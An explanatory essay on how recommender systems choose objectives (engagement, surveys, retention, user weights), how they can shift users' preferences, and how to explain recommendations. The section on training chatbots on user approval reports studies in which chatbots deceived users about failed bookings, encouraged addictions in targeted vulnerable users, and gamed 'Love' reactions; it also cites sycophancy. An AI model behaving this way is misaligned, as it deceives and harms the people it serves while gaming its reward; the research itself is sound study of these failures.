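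The audit is strong evidence that the ranking amplified anger beyond what users had chosen through the accounts they followed. It is weaker evidence that the ranking served users badly overall, since they slightly preferred its selection to the chronological one. The clear failure was in political content, where the ranking selected tweets that users wanted less.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked tweets by users' stated wishes. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. These tweets were happier and less angry, sad and partisan than those in the engagement feed. But they were less partisan almost entirely because fewer came from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side also fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.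 Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

The simulation could choose only from tweets that one of the other two feeds had already selected, so a real platform with millions of candidates might do better. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the audit covered only one moment.

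### Surveys and models that predict the answers

Instead of optimising for engagement, a platform can ask users what they think of individual items. Few users answer, so platforms train models to predict what the rest would have said. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already doing this. One said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers. They therefore explained only about 4% of the variation, which makes them a weak guide to what the other users would have said.

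Recent reports from the platforms look more encouraging. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which viewers rate how well a video matches their interests. Users agreed with 48.3% of the matches predicted by Meta's earlier rules, and with 63.2% of those predicted by a model trained on the survey answers. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%. Even so, more than a third of the model's predicted matches are wrong, and Meta uses the predictions as only one input to the ranking, giving likely matches a modest boost. Meta weights the answers to correct for differences in who responds, but still lists bias in survey sampling as a problem to solve.

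Kuaishou had few survey answers, and the viewing data outweighed them during training. Li and colleagues therefore train a separate part of the model on the answers, prevent the viewing data from changing that part, and adjust the main ranking towards the order it predicts. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and watch time rose by 0.56% and 0.46%.

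These are companies' accounts of their own products, and in both, satisfaction and engagement rose together. A change that made people happier while they watched less would reveal more about the conflict between them, but would be less likely to pass a company's launch review.

Surveys have problems besides the shortage of answers. Kuaishou asks its question only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video, so people who swipe away at once can't say that they disliked it. Li and colleagues support their questionnaire by showing that satisfied viewers also watched and liked more than usual. This suggests that people weren't answering at random, but it can't show that the answers capture what behaviour misses, which is the survey's purpose.

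Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Cunningham and colleagues report that people often answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" very differently. On a five-point scale, most people answer 4 or 5, so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" through three grades of praise to "absolutely outstanding". A company can influence the results by choosing the wording. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. A platform that chooses questions this way can cite users' answers as its reason for demoting posts it had already decided to demote.

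### Controls, returns and regret

Buttons such as "not interested", "mute" and "block" let people change their feed directly. They record deliberate wishes and cost the operator little, but Cunningham and colleagues put the use of controls other than following accounts at a few percent of users at most. Prompting people more often can help, and one platform increased participation up to tenfold this way.

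Feedback from the few who do respond can still help everyone else. Facebook predicted dislikes from signals such as closing a post and used the predictions in its ranking. Answers that posts were "worth your time" then rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. But some people report or block posts to harm an opponent, so platforms have to limit how much any one user's complaints count.

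When users leave a control alone, it is also hard to tell what they want. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid the like counts on their posts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, but 35% left them hidden when Meta had turned it on for them. The setting's apparent popularity depended on the default.

A shop can judge its recommendations by what happens after a purchase, such as whether the buyer returns the phone. Returning a phone takes effort, so a return is some evidence that the buyer was dissatisfied. But it arrives weeks later, and it doesn't reliably show whether the phone was good. A buyer may send back a good phone because it arrived scratched, or keep a bad one because returning it is too much trouble. If the shop trained its software to minimise returns, the software could also score well by recommending cheap phones that nobody bothers to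 send back. An informative measure can become useless once people make it their target, which economists call Goodhart's law.

Regret is closer to what the user thinks. A platform could ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare this with how long they did stay. In the model with two selves, the difference is p/(1 − p) on average, so it measures how tempting the content is. Kleinberg and colleagues advise against simply minimising regret, because people who never open the app have no regrets about using it. They suggest using surveys to diagnose the platform instead. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower reported satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement. This requires far fewer answers than ranking every item by survey would.

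### Whether people come back

Platforms often see retention, meaning whether users keep returning, as a better objective than clicks. This makes sense in the model with two selves, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But retention shows only that a visit is worth more than nothing. The user in the table above returns whether a session is worth 1 or 10.

Retention is also slow to measure. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) points out that it is hard to attribute to particular items because it reflects many interactions. Engineers therefore look for an earlier signal that predicts it. Pinterest used people's revisits, and *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that this improved long-term retention in an experiment on 24 million users. The company had previously tried making its recommendations more diverse, which cut clicks and saves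 by more than 1%.

At Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested a survey question that asked people how likely they were to come back for similar posts (*Retentive Relevance*, 2026). Adding the answers to a model that predicted whether someone would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. The researchers separately tested questions about whether the video was worth the viewer's time and whether it matched their interests, but neither significantly improved the prediction.

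"Was this video worth your time?" is about as close as a one-line survey gets to asking what users think on reflection, yet the answers added almost nothing to Meta's predictions of whether they would return the next day. Meta can therefore forecast retention almost as well without them, but the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to use retention as a proxy for welfare. A company that keeps whichever question best predicts retention will drop this one.

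In a 14-day test of the new signal, sessions per user rose only 0.03%, while "not interested" feedback fell 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues say they haven't established any longer-run benefit to users.

### Asking people for their weights

The phone shop instead asks buyers how much battery, price and camera matter to them. This measures buyers' priorities rather than their reactions to particular phones, so the shop can apply the answers to a phone nobody has bought yet. It also makes the objective easy to explain.

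*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a similar method for social media, which re-ranks people's own feeds by basic human values. Users could tell the re-ranked feed from their engagement feed more often than chance. According to the paper, the method depends on users understanding the values, a language model recognising them in posts, and the system accurately recording each user's weights. Another system, mentioned in *The Ranking Effect* (2025), offers 78 dimensions, including wisdom and usefulness, but few people are likely to adjust that many settings carefully.

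Phones have fewer features, but the shop still needs buyers to know what they want, and Jameson and colleagues observed that people often work out their criteria while choosing. Small mistakes in weighting those criteria matter. Suppose a buyer should have said 0.5 for battery, 0.3 for price and 0.2 for camera, but has just been admiring a friend's photographs and says 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Phone B still has the best fit, but its lead over Phone A shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.5.

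The scores for the phones can also measure the wrong thing. If the shop measures battery life by hours on standby, manufacturers have an incentive to improve standby time, even if buyers care more about how long the phone lasts in use.

### Preference, satisfaction and welfare

Better data would not settle whether a designer should optimise for preference, satisfaction or welfare. A preference is what someone wants or would choose, and satisfaction is how pleased they are with what they got. Neither guarantees welfare. A buyer may prefer product A in the shop and be pleased with it for months, without knowing that product B would have left them with a dead battery less often while travelling. Satisfaction can also rise because the system has changed what the person wants.

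Philosophers have long disagreed about what welfare is. Some say it is pleasant experience, others the fulfilment of a person's desires, and others a list of goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that benefit people whether or not they want them. Designers take a side when they choose a measure, often without noticing. Li and colleagues are unusually explicit about their choice. They base their questionnaire on the theory of experienced utility, in which something's value depends on how it feels to the person at the time. They distinguish this questionnaire from surveys about people's lasting interests or values, which could favour different videos.

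Ranking changes have little measurable effect on well-being, so it is hard to optimise for directly instead of through proxies. Cunningham and colleagues put the usual effects on broad outcomes such as well-being and polarisation below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with a major new ranking and users without it.

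Detecting effects this small requires large experiments. By the standard calculation, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, and about 157,000 in each for an effect of 0.01 SD. Hardly any shop could run an experiment that large for each change to its ranking. A null result also doesn't prove that a feed is harmless, because an effect can be small on average but large for a few people. Someone with an eating disorder may suffer from a feed full of diet videos that most users scroll past.

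Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* discusses a larger field experiment, in which researchers used a browser extension to change the ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The experiment included 9,386 people and tested five alternative rankings. On average, the new rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Stafford guesses that X had promoted infuriating content so heavily that people welcomed a rest from it. But participants also reported more negative experiences on social media, so it is hard to say whether they were better off.

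Choosing any of these measures over clicks invites the charge of paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. Kleinberg and colleagues are open to this charge because they treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual preferences. Someone who watches silly videos after a long shift may be resting, and may call it wasted time only because a survey makes them feel they should. Reflective preferences aren't always nicer, either. In the Twitter audit, people's considered answers favoured their own political side. Anyone who corrects for this, as Milli and colleagues did by breaking ties against hostile tweets, is no longer simply giving users what they say they want.

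The charge is serious, but it also applies to engagement ranking. Software that maximises clicks gives more weight to users' impulses than to their considered preferences, and users didn't choose that either. As the like-count example suggests, even a setting that people are free to change largely determines what they end up with. The sensible response is to make overriding people unnecessary where possible. A shop that puts B first, keeps A in view and explains that A has the better camera leaves the buyer free to disagree with its judgment. This is harder for a feed, where people make hundreds of small choices and won't read a reason for each.

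### How much weight should fit get?

Most companies would rather mix objectives than abandon engagement. Suppose the phone shop scores each phone by

score = (1 − w) × 100 × click rate + w × fit,

where w is a number between 0 and 1. The shop multiplies the click rate by 100 to bring it to roughly the same scale as fit. At w = 0 the shop ranks by clicks, and at w = 1 by fit.

| w | Phone A | Phone B | Phone C | Top phone |
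|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 8.00 | 7.00 | A |
| 0.5 | 8.65 | 7.80 | 7.00 | A |
| 0.7 | 7.31 | 7.72 | 7.00 | B |
| 1 | 5.30 | 7.60 | 7.00 | B |

Phone A's score is 12 − 6.7w and phone B's is 8 − 0.4w. They are equal when 6.3w = 4, so B overtakes A only when w exceeds about 0.63. A shop that gave its customers' interests half the weight would still recommend A, so the change would make no difference to this buyer.

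The threshold also depends on the arbitrary factor of 100. B would need a w of about 0.47 if the shop multiplied click rates by 50, and about 0.78 if it multiplied them by 200. A claim such as "fit counts for 60% of our ranking" is therefore meaningless unless the scales are also given. An auditor should ask how often the top recommendation would change if w were set to 1.

Setting w just above the threshold isn't safe. At w = 0.7, a more flattering photograph that raised A's click rate from 0.12 to 0.14 would lift A's score to 7.91 and put A back on top. The buyer who overstated the camera's importance would need a w above 0.89 to see B first.

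In practice, whoever runs the ranking sets w, usually with retention or sales in mind. Real rankings can have hundreds of terms, and Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed method for choosing their weights. Experiments are the most reliable way to choose them, but each has to be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations. Past data is easier to use, but it is hard to separate the effect of the weights from differences between users.

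Companies normally use both methods to find the weights that keep the most customers, so the commercial objective still determines the weights. A shop might choose w = 0.7 because that value led to the most phone sales over a year. If 0.4 led to the most sales the next year, the same policy would put A back on top, because the buyer's reasons would count only while they helped sales.

A shop that wanted to set w to benefit its buyers could randomly assign them different values of w and ask three months later whether they would choose the same phone again. It would need many buyers, and their answers would still measure satisfaction more than welfare. People can be content with a phone because they never tried the alternative. But the answers would be much better evidence than clicks, and the shop could check them against returns and repairs.

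Clicks may not deserve a separate place in the score. A buyer who keeps opening phones with good cameras may care about cameras more than they said. If so, the clicks are evidence about fit, and the shop should use them to improve its estimate of the buyer's weights. But the buyer may only have liked the photographs, so the shop should ask whether the camera should count for more before it changes the ranking.

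## Keeping the system from changing what users want

Software that ranks phones by fit can still change what buyers want if the shop scores it by how well the phones fit buyers at the end of their visit. The buyer who cares most about the battery can reach a fit of at most 7.6, with phone B, while the photographer reaches 8.1 with phone A. The software can therefore raise its score if, for instance, it shows the first buyer sample photographs until she says that the camera matters most. Her answers would be honest, and she may well be pleased with her phone.

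A preference shift is a change in what a user wants caused by the system's own choices. Better measurement doesn't remove the problem, because any measure that relies on users' own judgment, including a satisfaction survey, will rise if the system makes users easier to satisfy. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a gradual preference shift in which a system moves people towards commercially or politically valuable preferences while seeming to serve their wishes.

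### One step or many

Software is more likely to exploit this if its training rewards later outcomes. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, contrasts two ways of building a recommender. The usual kind ranks items by predicted clicks and is rewarded only for the next click, not for what its recommendation does to the user afterwards.

Reinforcement learning trains software by rewarding it over a sequence of actions. A recommender suggests an item, the user reacts, and the system records a reward. Watching or reading the item may slightly change the user's tastes, which affects how they react to later recommendations. Training makes the sequences with the highest total reward more likely. By trying enough sequences, the system can learn which early recommendations lead to higher rewards later, without being told that tastes can change.

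Suppose that each evening a viewer rates what she watched out of 10. She always gives a varied selection of films a 5. She gives a crime series a 3 on the first evening, but each episode she watches raises her rating by one point until it reaches 9.

| Evening | Total rating so far, varied films | Total rating so far, crime series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | 30 | 33 |
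| 10 | 50 | 69 |

A one-step system compares only the evening's rewards, 5 for a varied film and 3 for the crime series, so it picks a varied film. It does the same every evening, because she never watches enough crime to start liking it. A system that adds up the rewards over ten evenings picks the crime series. Designers usually discount later rewards, but this changes the system's choice only if they discount heavily. If each evening counts for 90% as much as the one before, the system still picks the crime series over ten evenings, but at 50% it picks varied films.

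A system can also benefit more from some tastes than from others. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that a service may have more content for one taste than for another, and that strong preferences can produce more engagement than mild ones. A system can also gain by making people more predictable, since it then makes fewer bad guesses.

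In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a result for simple cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, and the system plans enough steps ahead, the strategy that earns the most reward is always to change the person. Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points by showing him the first one, but this turns him into someone who gives 100 points for each one after that. The system breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead from the third.

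Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses users' trust later, so a one-step system will choose it, while a system with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. The 2024 paper notes that YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason. But lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait may also reward slower kinds of influence.

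### Estimating shifts and penalising them

The 2022 paper proposes that designers estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before they release it. They first train a model on records of the lists that users saw and the items they chose. The model learns to infer each user's preferences at every step, and is checked against what the user chose next. The designers then run the new recommender on simulated copies of those users. The model estimates a user's current preferences, the recommender offers a list, the model simulates a choice, and that choice is added to the user's history. After repeating this many times for many users, the designers can see where preferences would drift.

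The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, because nobody can observe preferences directly. It also requires a way to tell bad drift from good. Carroll and colleagues choose "safe shifts" that they trust not to be especially harmful and flag any large departure from them, rather than trying to define bad shifts. One candidate for a safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other, which they call natural preference shifts, is whatever change would occur if the user saw random recommendations.

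To measure the departure, they take the items a user chose under the new recommender and value them twice:

departure = value by the user's new preferences − value by the safe preferences.

The viewer's ten evenings of crime are worth 69 by her new taste and 30 (3 each) by her initial taste, a departure of 39. The penalised system maximises a weighted sum of the value by her current, initial and natural preferences. Suppose random films would not have changed her taste, so that her natural preferences match her initial ones, and all three terms count equally. The crime series then scores 69 + 30 + 30 = 129 and the varied films score 50 + 50 + 50 = 150, so the system recommends the varied films.

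Carroll and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated users, with and without the penalty.

| Value of the items chosen | One-step | Reinforcement learning | One-step, with penalty | Reinforcement learning, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
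| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement and drew users' preferences towards a single point. What users then chose had slightly negative value when measured by their initial preferences. The one-step system shifted preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, preferences stayed much closer to the safe shifts.

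The researchers describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which few companies would accept. The higher sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalised system was trained to maximise it. More encouragingly, the method worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on their estimated model of users instead of the true one. The sum was then 15.52, and engagement fell by only 14% compared with an unpenalised system trained the same way. But the estimated model overstated the unpenalised system's sum, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. An auditor who relied on the model would have ranked the two systems correctly but underestimated how bad the worse one was.

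All of these users were simulated, and their preferences changed according to a theory from economics. The researchers made some preferences more profitable than others so that the software would have an incentive to steer users toward them. The results show that this incentive can work as predicted and that a penalty can counter it, but not how often real recommenders steer users' preferences this way.

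A later proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), would use caps instead of a penalty. It would limit both the total change a system may cause and the change in any single step, measured against a baseline system. A cap of half a point per evening and three points in total would make the film service space out its crime episodes and stop halfway. The same cap would also hold back a viewer who was happily discovering a love of silent films.

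### What happens with real users

Ranking affects real people's attitudes, though the effect was small in the browser-extension experiment that Stafford describes. That experiment didn't test whether a system had learned to cause such shifts because they increased its reward. To test this, a platform could randomly assign some users to a one-step recommender and others to one with a long horizon, then compare their tastes after several months. It would have to measure those tastes outside the feed, since people using the feed can choose only from what it offers.

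People may also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to protect their preferences. In a related model, *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), opinions run from −1 to +1, and someone who clicks on everything ends up at a weighted average of their initial opinion and the one the platform keeps showing. For example, if their initial opinion is −1 and has a weight of 0.4, and the platform keeps showing +1, they end up at 0.2. Someone who gradually clicks less drifts back to −1, but only by eventually leaving the platform. It seems unfair to make users choose between using a service and keeping their own opinions.

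### Training chatbots on users' approval

Chatbots raise the same problem when companies train them on feedback from users, such as thumbs-up ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small chatbot that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process.

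The study used four settings. In the first, users talked about problems such as drinking or gambling. In the second, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed with an error they couldn't see. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful, and in the fourth, they raised political topics.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings and grew more extreme. The chatbot encouraged addictions, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, left out the dangers of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

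At first, every simulated user gave what the researchers call gameable feedback, meaning that the chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. This is unrealistic, so in the setting about personal problems the researchers reduced the share of such users to 2%. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else normal advice. According to the researchers' summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, vulnerable users received about as much harm at 2% as at higher shares. The researchers suggest that the number of such users matters more than their share, because the model needs only enough examples to learn the pattern. This is a concern for large services, where 2% of users can be millions of people.

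Neither of the main remedies was dependable. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when that data made up 75% of the training data. It also raised the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which made the chatbot look safer than it was. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but not in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

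The chatbot usually told people what they already wanted to hear, so most of this isn't preference shift in the strict sense. The booking chatbot that talked people out of a trip came closer, as did the one that made users more likely to try something harmful. These users were also simulated. Williams and colleagues reply that the results matter if even a small minority of real people give feedback like this, which seems likely.

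Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, provide evidence from real people. They trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to earn "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users gave to about 0.1% of its messages, and tested each version on at least a million prompts. The rate of Love reactions rose by 9.7% when training gave them a small weight (the true increase could be anywhere from under 1% to about 19%) and by 28% when the weight was three times as large.

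Users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version with the larger weight, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still typing. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before, and their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. Reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where people may be especially open to influence. But Han and colleagues measured only reactions and the chatbot's behaviour, so we can't tell whether anyone's preferences changed.

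Another team with a chatbot in public use decided against training directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that people often don't give a thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, but do when it gives the final answer. A model trained on these ratings therefore tends to give long answers instead of asking questions. This would be a serious fault in a phone shop's assistant, which needs to ask how the buyer will use the phone. The team still uses the ratings to help choose among candidate replies.

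In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic, an incident cited in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). Sycophancy can be subtler than agreement. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a model may build arguments for what the user already believes and suppress the evidence against it.

### Preferences about preferences

Penalties and caps discourage changes in preferences, but people often want their preferences to change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a system can distinguish welcome shifts from unwelcome ones only if it has information about users' preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them,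 so a system that held his taste constant would preserve a preference he wants to lose. People also care how their preferences change, and may welcome a change that comes from learning something but object to one that comes from pressure.

They therefore reject fixes based only on causes, including the comparison with random recommendations. They suggest that a system could warn users how an item may change them and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn about content. It could also show users the tastes it has inferred, so that a user listed as liking 1970s musicals could say that this was a passing mood.

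Their argument about what it takes to tell good shifts from bad ones is convincing, but it doesn't show that every remedy needs this knowledge. A company can stop training over long horizons, or refuse to train on thumbs-up ratings, without knowing anything about users' deeper wishes. This would remove some incentives to manipulate, though it would also prevent some welcome shifts.

Preferences about preferences do help in cases like those of Williams and colleagues. One of their vulnerable users has tried for years to quit smoking and asks whether it is too late. He may give a high rating to a chatbot that reassures him about smoking, but his message shows that he would rather not want cigarettes. A system that gave that wish priority over his rating would advise him better.

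Asking for consent is harder in a feed, because one crime episode hardly changes anybody but thirty may change what someone likes. A warning before every episode would seem absurd. The system would also have to predict the change, which Carroll and colleagues have done only for simulated users. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could also change people's preferences about their preferences. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, for example, he wants to see them and is glad that he does.

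A system that goes only by what users wanted before they used it cannot account for them changing their minds. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares eight ways to decide whose judgment should count and finds a flaw in each.

| What the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Their preferences at the end | Any change counts as good if they come to approve of it |
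| Their preferences at the start | The system locks in early tastes |
| The preferences they would have had without the system | The system can't help them improve on these |
| Their preferences at each moment, with no influence on how these develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Their preferences at the next step only | Clickbait still pays |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
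| Every set of preferences they could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

The last answer allows the system to influence people only if the outcome is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences they might end up with. A tutor could meet this condition if students would be glad of the lessons whether or not they came to love the subject. In Bob's case, only leaving him alone meets it.

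### Changes that come from reasons

Teachers, doctors and good friends change what we want, and we rarely object, perhaps because they give us reasons. By that standard, a change in what a user wants would be legitimate if it came about through reasons the user was shown and could have rejected. This extends Klenk's idea of revealing reasons from single choices to lasting preferences. If the shop points out that a buyer's old photographs of her children are blurred because her phone handles low light badly, and she decides that the camera matters more, the shop has helped her. Changing her mind with twelve glossy pictures would not meet the standard, because the pictures give her no reason to care more about the camera.

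A shop could test this by showing some buyers the pictures with the argument and others the pictures alone. If both groups increase the importance they give the camera by the same amount, the argument had no effect. This test would be much easier than finding out which preferences each buyer wants to have.

The standard is too strict for tastes that people acquire by experience. No argument will make someone enjoy mushrooms, but eating them a few times might. If someone who dislikes mushrooms asked a service for a mushroom recipe each week, the service would be changing his tastes by exposure, and there would be nothing wrong with that. The standard could allow this by requiring a reason for the process instead of for every step, since he had a reason to ask for the exposure. This would bring back Ashton and Franklin's consent, but the user would have to give it only once.

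This standard is too lenient about how the system selects its reasons. A shop that used only the true statements that sell best would give each buyer real reasons but leave out the reasons not to buy. The standard must therefore also cover reasons against the change and rule out choosing reasons by their effect on the score.

The reasons also have to be good, since a conspiracy theorist can cite plenty of bad ones. Language models make this problem worse because they can produce a justification for almost anything. In one test by Williams and colleagues, the model was given background in which thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. The trained model still wrote in its reasoning that recommending the drug was in his interest, because the doctors were wrong.

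The phone shop can manage these problems. It can check its statements about phones against test results, show a camera phone's drawbacks alongside its strengths, and tell the buyer that A is now first only because she has raised the camera's weight. It also shouldn't train the part of the software that talks to her on the fit she ends up with. Measuring fit by her final weights would reward the software for changing her mind, while using her initial weights would reward it for keeping her from changing it. The shop can use fit to rank the phones and judge the conversation by whether it gave her accurate information about them.

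## Producing reasons for and against a recommendation

A shop that ranks phones by how well they suit a buyer also has to explain the ranking in words that help the buyer choose. Designers can use several methods for this, alone or together.

| Method | Example of an explanation | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring by readable features | "B has the best battery, and battery life matters most to you." | Data on every feature, and the buyer's weights |
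| Similar users or items | "Buyers with priorities like yours rated B highly." | Ratings or purchases from many people |
| Paths in a knowledge graph | "B runs the same operating system as your laptop." | A network of linked facts about users and products |
| Counterfactual explanation | "Without these two purchases, we would have shown you C." | A ranking that software can rerun on an altered history |
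| Text written by an LLM | Any of these, in fluent prose | Facts to give the model, and a way to check what it writes |

### Scoring by features the buyer can read

The shop's fit score is a weighted sum, so the shop can split B's lead over another phone into one part per feature. Each part is the buyer's weight for that feature multiplied by the difference between the two phones' scores on that feature.

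| Feature | B compared with C | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.5 × (9 − 7) = +1.0 | 0.5 × (9 − 4) = +2.5 |
| Price | 0.3 × (7 − 9) = −0.6 | 0.3 × (7 − 5) = +0.6 |
| Camera | 0.2 × (5 − 4) = +0.2 | 0.2 × (5 − 9) = −0.8 |
| B's lead | +0.6 | +2.3 |

The positive numbers are reasons to choose B over the other phone, and the negative ones are reasons against B, so the shop doesn't need a separate method for finding drawbacks. Together they support an explanation like this:

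> We suggest phone B because you said battery life matters most, and B has the best battery of the three. Phone C is a close second. It costs less, but its battery doesn't last as long. Phone A has a much better camera than B, but it has the weakest battery and costs the most.

This leaves out only that B's camera is slightly better than C's, which is worth 0.2 points. The shop would get the same result by mentioning every difference worth at least 0.5 points. Klenk didn't settle how many drawbacks a buyer should hear about, and a cut-off at least gives the shop a definite answer. But the shop has to set it in advance and use the same one for advantages and drawbacks. With a cut-off of 0.7, the buyer would hear about B's battery but not that C is cheaper.

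Pu and Chen (2006), in *Trust Building with Explanation Interfaces*, worked out how to present trade-offs like these for a longer list of products. They put the best match at the top and group the others by how they differ from it. For example, one heading might introduce notebooks that are cheaper and faster but heavier. After testing more than 13 paper prototypes with users, they recommended headings in conversational language that name both gains and losses. Many users said they couldn't handle trade-offs among more than three features.

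Pu and Chen rank the products within each group by "exchange rate", which is a product's weighted gains minus its weighted losses compared with the top product. This is almost the calculation in the table above, except that they first divide each difference by the feature's range to make euros and gigabytes comparable. In their study, 72 people tried both this layout and a ranked list with pop-up "why" notes. They rated the grouped layout as more competent (3.31 against 2.75 out of 5) and were more inclined to use it again (3.27 against 2.67). They took about 2.6 minutes to choose with either one.

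*Explaining Recommendations Based on Feature Sentiments in Product Reviews* (Chen and Wang, 2017) adds customers' opinions to the score, because specifications don't cover everything buyers care about. The software finds mentions of a feature in reviews and rates the adjectives within three words of it from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). Buyers can then see from a heading that a group of cameras has a longer zoom and better opinions from owners about weight, but costs more. A phone shop could use owners' complaints about the battery to correct a manufacturer's flattering figure for standby time.

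A weighted sum lets an excellent camera make up for any battery, however bad, even though the buyer can't use the camera once the battery is dead. The shop can reduce this problem by letting buyers set minimum requirements before it adds up the scores.

### Asking for weights can steer the answer

The buyer's weights come from a form, and whoever designs the form can influence the result. Chen and Wang's system gives each feature a default weight of 3 out of 5. It also has a "Better Products" button beside each recommendation. If the buyer clicks the button for a product in a group with a better camera but a worse battery and price, the system resets the camera's weight to 5 and the weights for battery and price to 1.

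The table below shows how such choices would affect the phone shop. To make the totals comparable, the weights always add up to 1.

| What happens | Battery | Price | Camera | Fit of A | Fit of B | Fit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer sets her own weights | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 5.3 | **7.6** | 7.0 |
| She leaves every feature at the default | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 6.0 | **7.0** | 6.7 |
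| The same, but the form lists front and rear cameras separately | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | **6.8** | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| The form doesn't ask about batteries | – | 0.60 | 0.40 | 6.6 | 6.2 | **7.0** |
| She clicks "Better Products" on a phone with a better camera | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.71 | **7.7** | 5.9 | 5.1 |

Splitting the camera into two lines puts A first for a buyer who leaves the form unchanged. Leaving out the battery puts B last. In each case the shop could accurately explain its recommendation from the weights it has, but those weights would no longer be the buyer's. The click is especially risky because the system treats brief curiosity as a complete change of priorities.

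Defaults are hard to avoid because many buyers don't know what they need. *Featuristic* (Naveed and Ziegler) offers camera buyers ready-made sets of features for five uses, such as sports or portraits, taken from a camera website. Buyers can drop features from a set and change the importance of each one at any time. This seems a sensible compromise if the shop tells buyers what it has assumed, for instance "We've assumed you travel a lot." The shop could also give different buyers differently worded forms. If the wording often changed which phone came first, the shop would know that its rankings partly reflected the wording.

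### Similar users and similar items

Systems like MovieLens predict a user's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Others use the user's own ratings of comparable products. The natural explanations are "People like you rated this highly" and "You liked something similar".

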